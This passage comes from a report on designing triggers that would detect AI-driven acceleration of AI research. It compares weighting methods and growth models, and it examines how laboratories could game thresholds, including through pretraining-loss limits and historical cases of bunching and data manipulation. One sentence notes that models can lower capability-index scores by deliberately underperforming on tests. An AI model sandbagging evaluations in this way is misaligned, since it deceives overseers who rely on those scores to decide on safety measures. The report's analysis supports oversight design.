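1. Build a model of how the virus spreads under each of four stages of restrictions, and fit it to local hospital data.
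2. Give each stage a daily cost ten times that of the stage below.
3. Simulate a year 300 times for each set of thresholds.
4. Choose the set with the lowest cost among those that keep intensive care within capacity in at least 95% of simulations.

With 331 intensive care beds available, the thresholds for the three stricter stages came out at 10, 20 and 120 daily hospital admissions, averaged over a week. Each stage had to last at least two weeks. Yang and colleagues then compared this rule with others in 300 new simulations:

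| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of exceeding intensive care capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages, based on admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, based on admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| French thresholds, based on intensive care occupancy | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard thresholds, based on cases | 42 | 0% |

The French thresholds did badly on both measures. Intensive care beds fill late in a wave, so the strictest stage began too late to prevent an overflow and then had to last longer. But the comparison favours Austin's rule, because Yang and colleagues had tuned only the admissions thresholds to Austin. Better-chosen case thresholds might also have done well.

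In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The model showed that the two strictest stages now had to begin earlier. The city lowered the thresholds but did not announce the change until admissions began to rise, for fear of undermining public trust. It moved to the strictest stage on 23 December, and intensive care use peaked just below 200 beds on 12 January.

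By March 2021 Austin's county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 across Texas. The lower rate is encouraging but doesn't prove that the alerts worked, since Texas cities differ in age, wealth and willingness to follow advice. The city's mayor and others who helped to run the system also co-wrote the study. The alerts did not give the city more legal power. When Austin ordered restaurants to stop indoor service late in the evening over New Year, the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order.

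### Keeping an AI trigger up to date

The CDC could have found out sooner that hospital admissions determined nearly all its levels. An AI laboratory with a composite trigger could check for the same problem by replaying past quarters with one indicator left out each time. If leaving out an indicator never changes the decision, it doesn't belong in the formula, although it may still belong on the dashboard because it could prompt further investigation, as the rise in Kent's cases led scientists to look for a cause.

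Indicators of AI self-acceleration also change their meaning. Merged code became weaker evidence of faster research once Claude wrote most of it, so a threshold for code output would have needed revision, just as case thresholds did after vaccination and home testing. Anthropic revised its threshold twice in the months before it first mattered. Reviewing thresholds on a fixed schedule and publishing any change immediately would make it harder to move a threshold just because a laboratory was about to cross it.

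Austin's method is a better way to decide how far a threshold should move. Suppose a laboratory releases a new generation of models every eight months and needs four months to test each one for dangerous behaviour. Progress could double in speed before new generations arrived faster than the laboratory could test them. If testing time rose to six months, the limit would fall to 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.3 times the current pace. Outsiders could check that change, whereas a twofold threshold with no stated purpose provides no basis for deciding when to revise it.

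Bilinski and colleagues' adaptive method would be much harder to copy, because it relies on a steady supply of new death figures and AI self-acceleration has no equivalent.

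## How can weights be set when no intelligence explosion has ever happened?

Health officials could check a COVID-19 threshold against deaths three weeks later, and economists fitted their weights to dozens of past crises. Nobody can do this for AI self-acceleration, because there are no past events to count. Any hit rate from zero to 100% fits the record equally well. The record is also a poor guide to false alarm rates. There have been plenty of quiet quarters, but AI did almost no research in most of them, so they offer little help in telling a harmless quarter from a dangerous one now that AI leads a fourth of the work at one laboratory.

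A bright line has this problem in one number, its threshold. A weighted sum of five indicators has it in five. If x is a reading, t its threshold and w its weight, the rule fires when

(w1/t1) × x1 + (w2/t2) × x2 + … + (w5/t5) × x5 ≥ 1

and each of the five fractions is a guess. Halving a threshold has the same effect as doubling the weight and leaving the others alone, so a committee that debates only the weights has dealt with half of the problem.

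### Equal weights

The simplest answer is to give every indicator the same weight, which works better than one might expect. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared equal weights with fitted weights, random weights and human judges. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, so 1 would be perfect:

| Outcome to predict | Data | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
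|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights predicted better than equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, who were by far the largest sample. In small samples, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes puts the minimum for fitting weights at 15 to 20 observations per predictor, or 75 to 100 observations for five indicators. Even if intelligence explosions had occurred during the period covered, collecting that many quarterly readings would take about 20 years.

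Equal weights do well because the exact weights often matter little. If two indicators X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, even though they weight the indicators in opposite ways. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.95. Indicators from a common source provide less evidence, but the choice of weights also matters less.

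For this method, the indicators need a common scale and should not be negatively correlated, and the designer must know which direction is bad. The direction can be hard to determine. For example, if fewer AI errors slip past human review, oversight may be improving, or AI may have become good enough to take over more of the research.

*The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes a dispute among statisticians over equal weights. Wainer thought they were beneficial in almost any circumstance, but Pruzek and Frederick thought so only in very limited situations. For AI, there are no fitted weights to use instead, so equal weights are a reasonable default.

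Equal weights don't supply a threshold, though. Critics objected to Dawes that correlations ignore how serious each kind of mistake is. He replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with ten places, for example, only needs to rank its applicants. A trigger also needs a cutoff. Equal weights may show that this quarter is more worrying than the last, or that one laboratory is further along than another, but someone still has to decide what level of concern should set off the trigger.

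Equal weights can also settle a political argument. In 1974 Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and each side argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, had ballistics experts rate the candidates on each aim, and weighted the aims equally because the policymakers could not agree on any other weights. The city council accepted the result. It helped that only eight bullets were in serious contention. For every other bullet, some rival was at least as good on every aim and better on at least one.

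### Testing the experts first

A designer could instead ask experts how informative each indicator is and enter their answers directly into a Bayesian sum. If an indicator has a hit rate of 0.8, passing it adds 3 points when the experts put its false alarm rate at 0.1, but only 2 when they put it at 0.2.

The difficulty is knowing which experts to believe. Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests them first, on questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the procedure:

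1. Experts answer a set of calibration questions, often ten, from their own field. The analysts know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
2. Analysts score each expert's accuracy by asking how often a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance. If three true values out of ten fall outside the ranges, the answer is 7%. If five do, it is 0.2%.
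3. They multiply this by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because a range from zero to a million is safe but useless.
4. They combine the experts' answers to the real questions, using these scores as weights. Experts below a cutoff get no weight at all.

The test is severe, and only 87 of about 320 experts in 33 studies had an accuracy score above 5%. It also seems worthwhile. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) used some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies.

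In one of Colson and Cooke's examples, nine experts estimated what fishing in the Great Lakes would be like if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened and ships had never brought in invasive species. Those estimates can't be checked, but the experts also answered 13 questions about real fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006 before the official figures came out, and only two did well enough for their estimates to count. Anthropic's threshold requires a similar estimate of how fast AI would be improving now without AI's help. Calibration questions could cover the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, or the figure in Anthropic's next report for the share of research led by AI.

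Ten questions may be too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. An expert's errors on AI questions would also tend to share a cause. If the next model is unexpectedly strong, an expert may get the benchmark score, the time horizon and the automation share all wrong. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimates that in three social science studies with this problem, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In his simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

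Even an expert who passes has shown skill only at forecasting ordinary quarters. Colson and Cooke write that the method suits quantities that are measurable in theory but not in practice, and that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. The method is arguably suited to estimating the pace of progress without AI's help. It is much less suited to estimating an indicator's hit rate before an intelligence explosion, which depends partly on what laboratories and governments choose to do.

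### What forecasters would learn from each signal

Forecasters can indirectly give a signal a weight by estimating how likely an acceleration is now and how likely it would be after the signal. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, made these estimates for a threefold acceleration, defined as a two-year period before 2029 with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

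| Group | Median forecast | If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | Implied likelihood ratio | Points in a Bayesian sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The last two columns come from dividing the odds after the signal by the odds before it. The superforecasters' answers give the signal about 30 times as much weight as the experts' answers do, although the two groups end up with similar forecasts. One explanation is that the experts already expected AI to reach that level, with or without an acceleration. Both groups would change their forecasts little if AI beat people at RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many participants expected that by 2027 anyway. The experts would change theirs much more if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They would then consider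 a threefold acceleration more likely than not, which implies a ratio above 4.

METR calls these results only suggestive, and the ratios here come from group medians rather than any one person's reasoning. Nobody can fully score the forecasts until 2029. Well-informed people have already underestimated the acceleration in 2026, which is some reason to doubt such panels. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times for Anthropic.

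### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Growth models of AI research calculate the outcome from opinions about its causes, so nobody has to estimate the outcome directly. Cotra's estimate that doubling overall progress takes a researcher uplift of about ten came from such a model.

Cotra's first step concerns algorithms. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, which Anthropic calls compute multipliers. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If each normally supplies half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

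The second step goes from algorithms to people. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on two inputs:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a is 0.5. A speedup of 2 to 3 times then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour if experiment compute stays the same. Cotra raises this to about 10 times to allow for ideas getting harder to find.

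The answer depends heavily on a, which nobody has measured well:

| Labour exponent a | Uplift needed if algorithms must improve 2× as fast | Uplift needed if 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Kwa) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

A lower exponent means computing power matters more. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that most of the AI researchers interviewed saw the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, which suggests a lower exponent, towards the top of the table.

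The formula may also be wrong. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general one, in which σ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Cobb-Douglas is the special case where σ is 1. If σ is 0.8 and the inputs start out equally important, the required uplift rises from 4–9 to about 5–14. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can't make algorithms improve more than twice as fast, so a threefold speedup is impossible without more computing power.

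Cotra notes that her 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The match is encouraging, but with answers running from under 3 to 39, it would have been easy to find a plausible exponent that matched. The same model can also be run in the other direction, from researchers' productivity to the speed of progress. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* took Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive and concluded that progress was about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra's first two steps give 1.13 to 1.18 for the same input. But the staff's own estimate at the time was 4, which would give 1.5 to 1.7. The models agree fairly well, and most of the disagreement comes from their inputs.

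Larger models also rely on expert judgement, though less directly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that AI able to automate AI research would at first speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It bases this estimate partly on surveys of researchers.

Evidence that could narrow the range exists, but outsiders can't see it. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

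A growth model is still useful for keeping a dashboard's thresholds consistent. If the threshold for the progress rate is 2, Cotra's calculation implies a threshold of at least 4 for researcher uplift, and probably nearer 10. If the uplift threshold is set at 2.5 instead, the dashboard will show a warning for uplift long before it shows one for progress, and the committee should know that this gap results from the chosen thresholds.

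### The acceleration of 2024

Designers could also learn from events that resemble an intelligence explosion. The best candidate is the 2024 speedup in AI capabilities. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether capabilities had accelerated, using its own index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of trend to the early data for each metric and checked how well each trend predicted the next six months. Then it added more data and repeated the test.

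Three of the four metrics had accelerated. Two straight lines predicted them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves predicted the metrics nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and laboratories had not been training models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could have missed a change.

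Suppose a designer treats the 2024 acceleration as the event to detect and fits the weights to it. Mathematics and programming scores began rising faster that year, so they get high weights. The share of research led by AI gets a weight of zero, because it was still under 1% in February 2026 and gave no warning in 2024. The resulting trigger would fire whenever a laboratory found a better training method, and would exclude the indicator that best shows whether AI is doing the research.

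The episode is more useful as a test for false alarms. A trigger meant to detect acceleration caused by AI should not have fired in 2024. A bright line on the progress rate would have come close to firing, while a rule that also required AI to lead a tenth of the research would not have come close. This is only one case, but it supports measuring the cause of progress separately from its pace.

Later near-events are harder to classify. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared to bring six months of progress in two months, Todd listed four possible explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, a general improvement in agentic skills, and faster research thanks to AI. He thought the first two were the most plausible. The trigger is meant to detect only the fourth, and a designer who has to guess the cause of each near-event will build that guess into the weights.

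### Drawing the weights at random

None of these methods gives weights that everyone should accept, so it makes sense to check how much the weights matter. Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of their datasets. A laboratory can do the same with its own readings and count how often the decision changes.

Here are three invented quarters with four indicators: the progress rate, researcher uplift, the share of research led by AI, and errors that slip past review. Every set of weights that adds up to 1 is equally likely, and the index fires at 1:

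| Quarter | Readings ÷ thresholds | Index with equal weights | Share of random weightings that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.88, does not fire | 4% |
| Second | 0.9, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.03, fires | 61% |
| Third | 1.1, 1.5, 1.4, 0.9 | 1.23, fires | 98% |

There is little point in arguing about weights in the first and third quarters. In the second, the index fires under equal weights but not under 39% of the possible weightings. The laboratory should publish that percentage alongside the index. A rule could even use the share of weightings under which the index fires, requiring a confidential report above 50% and an inspection only above 95%.

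The 61% measures only how much the decision depends on the weights, not the probability of danger, and it includes some implausible weightings that put almost everything on one indicator. The thresholds need to be varied in the same way. In the second quarter, raising the uplift threshold from 2.5 to 3 lowers the equal-weight index to 0.98, and the alarm stops.

A bright line needs this test as well, because using a single number makes the guess easier to see but no more accurate. Suppose the threshold is twice the baseline rate of progress, and the rates in the three quarters are 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 times the baseline. If reasonable people would put the threshold anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, with no value more likely than another, the line fires for none of those values in the first quarter, 30% in the second and 70% in the third.

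### Revising the rule without weakening it

Weights that start as guesses should change as evidence comes in and as indicators stop being informative, a problem that Kinniment and colleagues encountered in their capability tests. Setting a fixed date for each review helps, but a scheduled revision can still loosen a trigger without anyone announcing it.

A trigger can miss sustained acceleration if its baseline is updated every year. Suppose progress gets 45% faster each year. After two years it is 2.1 times as fast as at the start, enough to cross a twofold threshold measured from a fixed baseline. If each year is instead compared with the one before, the ratio is always 1.45 and the trigger never fires.

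A composite index allows smaller adjustments that are harder to notice. In the second quarter above, moving seven percentage points of weight from researcher uplift to review errors would bring the index just below 1. The new weights, 18% and 32% instead of 25% each, would still look sensible.

A ban on loosening would go too far, because loosening is sometimes right. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra argues, the uplift needed to double progress has risen from between 4 and 9 to about 10, and a threshold for researcher uplift should rise with it. But a laboratory whose staff report an uplift of 8 would have an obvious interest in reaching the same conclusion.

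When a laboratory revises the weights, it should rerun past quarters under both the old and new versions of the rule, and an outside evaluator should approve any change that would have prevented an earlier alarm. The old version should also stay in force alongside the new one for another year. The laboratory could then correct a bad weight, but could not use the correction to cancel an alarm that had already begun.

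## Which design is harder to game?

A laboratory can avoid an alarm by gaming the readings, even if the trigger's weights stay fixed. Gaming means changing the measured number without changing the danger it stands for, and a laboratory has more reason to do it when the trigger leads to a burdensome response, such as a pause. A composite gives the laboratory several numbers to manipulate instead of the single number in a bright line. The additional numbers can make gaming harder or easier, depending on the aggregation rule.

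### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave his law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four versions of the law, of which only the last requires an opponent.

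The regressional version comes from noise. If a laboratory trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, that version is probably good but also lucky, so its score overstates its ability. The extremal version appears when conditions move outside the range where a measure used to work. For example, the amount of merged code was a fair guide to research output only while people wrote the code.

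The causal version of Goodhart's law occurs when someone changes a measure that is correlated with the thing they care about but doesn't cause it. Staff tend to report larger speedups when AI really is speeding up research. If a company reminds its staff that people usually overestimate such gains, the speedups they report will fall, but the research will go on just as fast.

In the adversarial version, someone with other aims changes the measure on purpose. Anthropic's automation index separates tasks that AI leads from tasks on which it collaborates. A laboratory close to a threshold could move many tasks down a level by adding a human approval step that nobody takes seriously. If reviewers did take the step seriously, AI would have less control over the research, which is a response the trigger should encourage.

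### Fraud and lawful adaptation

A laboratory can game a trigger by reporting a false number, which is fraud, or by moving its work to something the trigger doesn't measure while reporting accurate numbers, which is usually legal. The two need different defences, because auditing the reported figures can expose only the first.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the second problem in 1991. In their model a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Higher pay for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. An employer may therefore do better with a fixed wage, even if it has a good measure of one task.

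A trigger threatens a penalty rather than offering a reward, so it pushes effort away from whatever it measures. Suppose a laboratory has ten research teams. Each adds 2 points a year to a capability index if it works on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Each adds 1.5 points if it works on reinforcement learning, a later stage. With every team on pretraining, the index rises by 20 points a year. If a regulator stops progress in pretraining, the teams can switch to reinforcement learning without breaking any rule, and the index still rises by 15 points a year, a quarter less than before.

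Rules aimed at the size of pretraining runs could miss new capabilities even if no company tried to evade the rules. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that nearly every major AI regulation, including laws with training-compute thresholds, assumed that new capabilities came mainly from larger pretraining runs. Companies were already getting new capabilities from reasoning models instead.

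### OpenAI's proposal for limits on loss

The same issue came up in a public exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. It concerned pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A token is a short piece of text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure expressed as e^loss, which is 4 for the first model and 2 for the second.

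On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models' losses and use them in shared safety standards. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

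Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later with his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, both report:

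| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | similar for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | similar for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | similar for all three Sonnets | 140 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so Claude and GPT losses aren't comparable. Among OpenAI's models, the score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scores 12 points higher.

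The AECI may overstate how much more capable o3 is in general, because benchmarks contain many of the easily checked tasks that suit reinforcement learning. Loss is still a poor trigger for self-acceleration, because programming is one of those tasks and also a large part of AI research.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company can make the number worse without making the model worse. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he thinks changes to training could do this at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test text contributes −ln(0), which is infinite, and this makes the average infinite. That trick would be obvious, but subtler ones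 may exist.

Changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is much less obvious. Suppose a model's total loss on a 100-character passage is 20. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 25 tokens, the loss per token is 0.8. If it cuts it into 20 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token is 1.0, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. A regulator can solve this particular problem by dividing by characters, which gives 0.2 both times. A new tokenizer can also shift the number when nobody is trying to game it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for a new tokenizer in GPT-4o.

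Larsen and colleagues doubt that an auditor could always say what counts as gaming. A company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, even though the model's loss at predicting the next token could get worse.

The third drawback is that companies can adapt lawfully. A limit on pretraining gives them a reason to put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people don't want. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A loss limit could therefore fail to hold down AI's abilities and also make AI more dangerous at a given level of ability.

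### What speaks for loss

Loss still distinguishes between models that get almost every benchmark question right. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Faisal reports Kaplan's view that loss usually sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A low loss is then good evidence that a model is strong, so a trigger based on loss would raise few false alarms about capability. It might miss many strong models, though, because a high loss doesn't show that a model is weak.

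Pachocki named several weaknesses himself, including gains made outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. He also proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, so Kaplan's examples count against a limit on loss alone more than against the whole proposal. Larsen and colleagues would support even the simple version if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think auditors would notice the worst gaming and could then improve the standard.

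They worry more about unused progress, because researchers could keep inventing better training methods while the limit is in force. If someone stole those methods, the company broke the limit, or the standard became looser, capabilities could quickly catch up with the old trend. A trigger based only on the loss of finished models would not detect this progress while it remained unused.

OpenAI's curve also shows how much a trigger's result depends on which number it uses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's graph, leaving out the company's internal model. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open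 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index show no matching break. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning. Improvements in that skill would raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, which could explain why the indices were rising before 2026, when loss was nearly flat. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

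Mowshowitz points out, however, that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. The capability indices, in turn, did not show the break of 2026. A company that could pick its indicator after seeing both curves could report a sevenfold acceleration or none at all.

### The cost of silencing a rule

Reading both numbers would close that gap, but only with the right aggregation rule. Suppose a trigger has n signals, all of them would pass their thresholds, and the rule fires when at least k do. To keep it quiet, a laboratory has to leave no more than k − 1 signals over their thresholds. The number it must suppress is therefore

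n − (k − 1) = n − k + 1

A sensible cheat starts with the signals that are easiest to change, so the cost of silencing the rule is the sum of the n − k + 1 lowest costs. Here are the results for five signals that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to suppress, in whatever unit the laboratory cares about. The false alarm rates are those from the earlier example of five independent indicators:

| Rule | Signals to suppress | Cost | False alarm rate |
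|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 1 | 1 to 5 | 0.10 |
| Any one of five (OR) | 5 | 15 | 0.41 |
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 10 | 0.081 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 6 | 0.009 |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 3 | 0.0005 |
| All five (AND) | 1 | 1 | 0.00001 |

Only some composite rules are therefore harder to game than a single bright line. Silencing the 3-of-5 rule is harder than silencing even the best single indicator. But silencing the weakest signal is enough to silence the AND rule, so a bright line on any of the other four would be harder to silence. Anthropic's twofold threshold has this weakness because it requires both pace and cause.

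Extra indicators can also make a trigger easier to game. If suppressing each of five indicators takes 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 units of effort, keeping a 3-of-5 rule from firing takes 3 units, while keeping a bright line on one of the two robust indicators from firing takes 5. This happens when a designer pads a dashboard with staff surveys and code counts and then lets the majority decide.

The formula measures how hard the rule is to game when the evidence is overwhelming. If only three of the five signals would pass, suppressing one of them keeps the 3-of-5 rule from triggering. Gaming is therefore easiest in borderline cases like Anthropic's in the summer of 2026. It is easier still if one change, such as choosing different models to test, moves several signals that share a source.

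A weighted sum has a different weakness. In an earlier example, five equally weighted readings of 2.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 times their thresholds gave an index of 1.04. If the laboratory lowers the first reading to 1.79, the index falls below 1 and the alarm stops, although that reading is still far above its threshold.

When every reading is high, a weighted sum is harder to game than a geometric mean. If all five readings are 1.3, faking a zero for one of them still leaves the weighted sum at 1.04, so the trigger fires. The geometric mean is more sensitive to a single low reading, so faking one at 0.35 would stop the trigger from firing.

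A false alarm is easiest to set off under the OR rule and hardest under the AND rule, the reverse of suppressing a real alarm. When no signals are active, someone has to raise k of them to set off a false alarm. If the five signals again take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of effort, this takes at least 1 unit under the OR rule and 15 under the AND rule. The difference could matter if an alarm at one company also restricted its competitors.

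For loss and a capability index, the formula favours an OR rule, which triggers when a model reaches either limit. GPT-4.5 would have reached a loss limit of 0.89, and o3 would have reached an index limit of 140. An AND rule with the same limits would not have triggered for either model. Models can also lower their score on a capability index by deliberately underperforming on tests, whether or not their developers train them to.

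### Firms and banks near a threshold

Organisations in other fields have responded to thresholds in this way. French firms take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found more than twice as many French firms with 49 employees as with 50.

Some of those firms really did stay small, which is lawful adaptation, but others seem to have misreported their size. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2022) compared the staff numbers firms declared on their tax forms with payroll records and found a much weaker spike in the payroll records. The tax data alone could not have shown how much of the bunching was fraud.

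A composite doesn't prevent this. Regulators score banks on size, complexity and three other categories, each weighted 20%, to decide which are important enough to the world economy to need extra capital. The score has traditionally depended on each bank's year-end position. Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that large banks cut back several of the measured activities as the year ended, which lowered their capital requirements. The effect was stronger in banks with more to gain and in those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust, which is roughly what the formula for silencing costs predicts.

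In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures, so that a bank would have to stay smaller all year to lower its score. Indicators for AI laboratories also need to be averaged over the year. Anthropic's published split of computing power covers a single week in July, and a laboratory that knew the week in advance could move a training run to the following week.

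### Doing Business: a composite that its own staff altered

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. It combined 41 indicators in ten equally weighted areas, and governments cared a great deal about their rank.

Many governments adapted lawfully to the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The report collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities could raise the country's rank even if companies elsewhere noticed little difference. Some of the reforms were real improvements, which lawful adaptation can produce when a measure is close to what people want.

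Bank staff also manipulated the data. In draft results for the 2018 edition, China had fallen seven places to 85th. According to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank published in 2021, staff then looked for ways to raise China's score. They considered combining its data with Hong Kong's, but instead changed China's data in three of the ten areas. The score rose by less than one point out of 100, which returned China to 78th place. The investigators blamed pressure from the offices of the Bank's leaders, who were seeking support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, then the chief executive, disputed the findings about her role. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

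The index's 41 indicators did not protect it, because they gave staff more places to look for a helpful change, and each change was small and easy to defend on its own. The published formula did help reviewers, who could later restore the original data and calculate what China's rank should have been. Reviewers can't repeat the calculation in this way when a committee weighs a dashboard by judgement. A company can also influence the committee's members directly, without changing the data.

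The people who altered the data worked for the World Bank, which calculated the index. Anthropic calculates the AECI itself and has much more at stake in the result than the World Bank had in China's rank.

### Which defences work?

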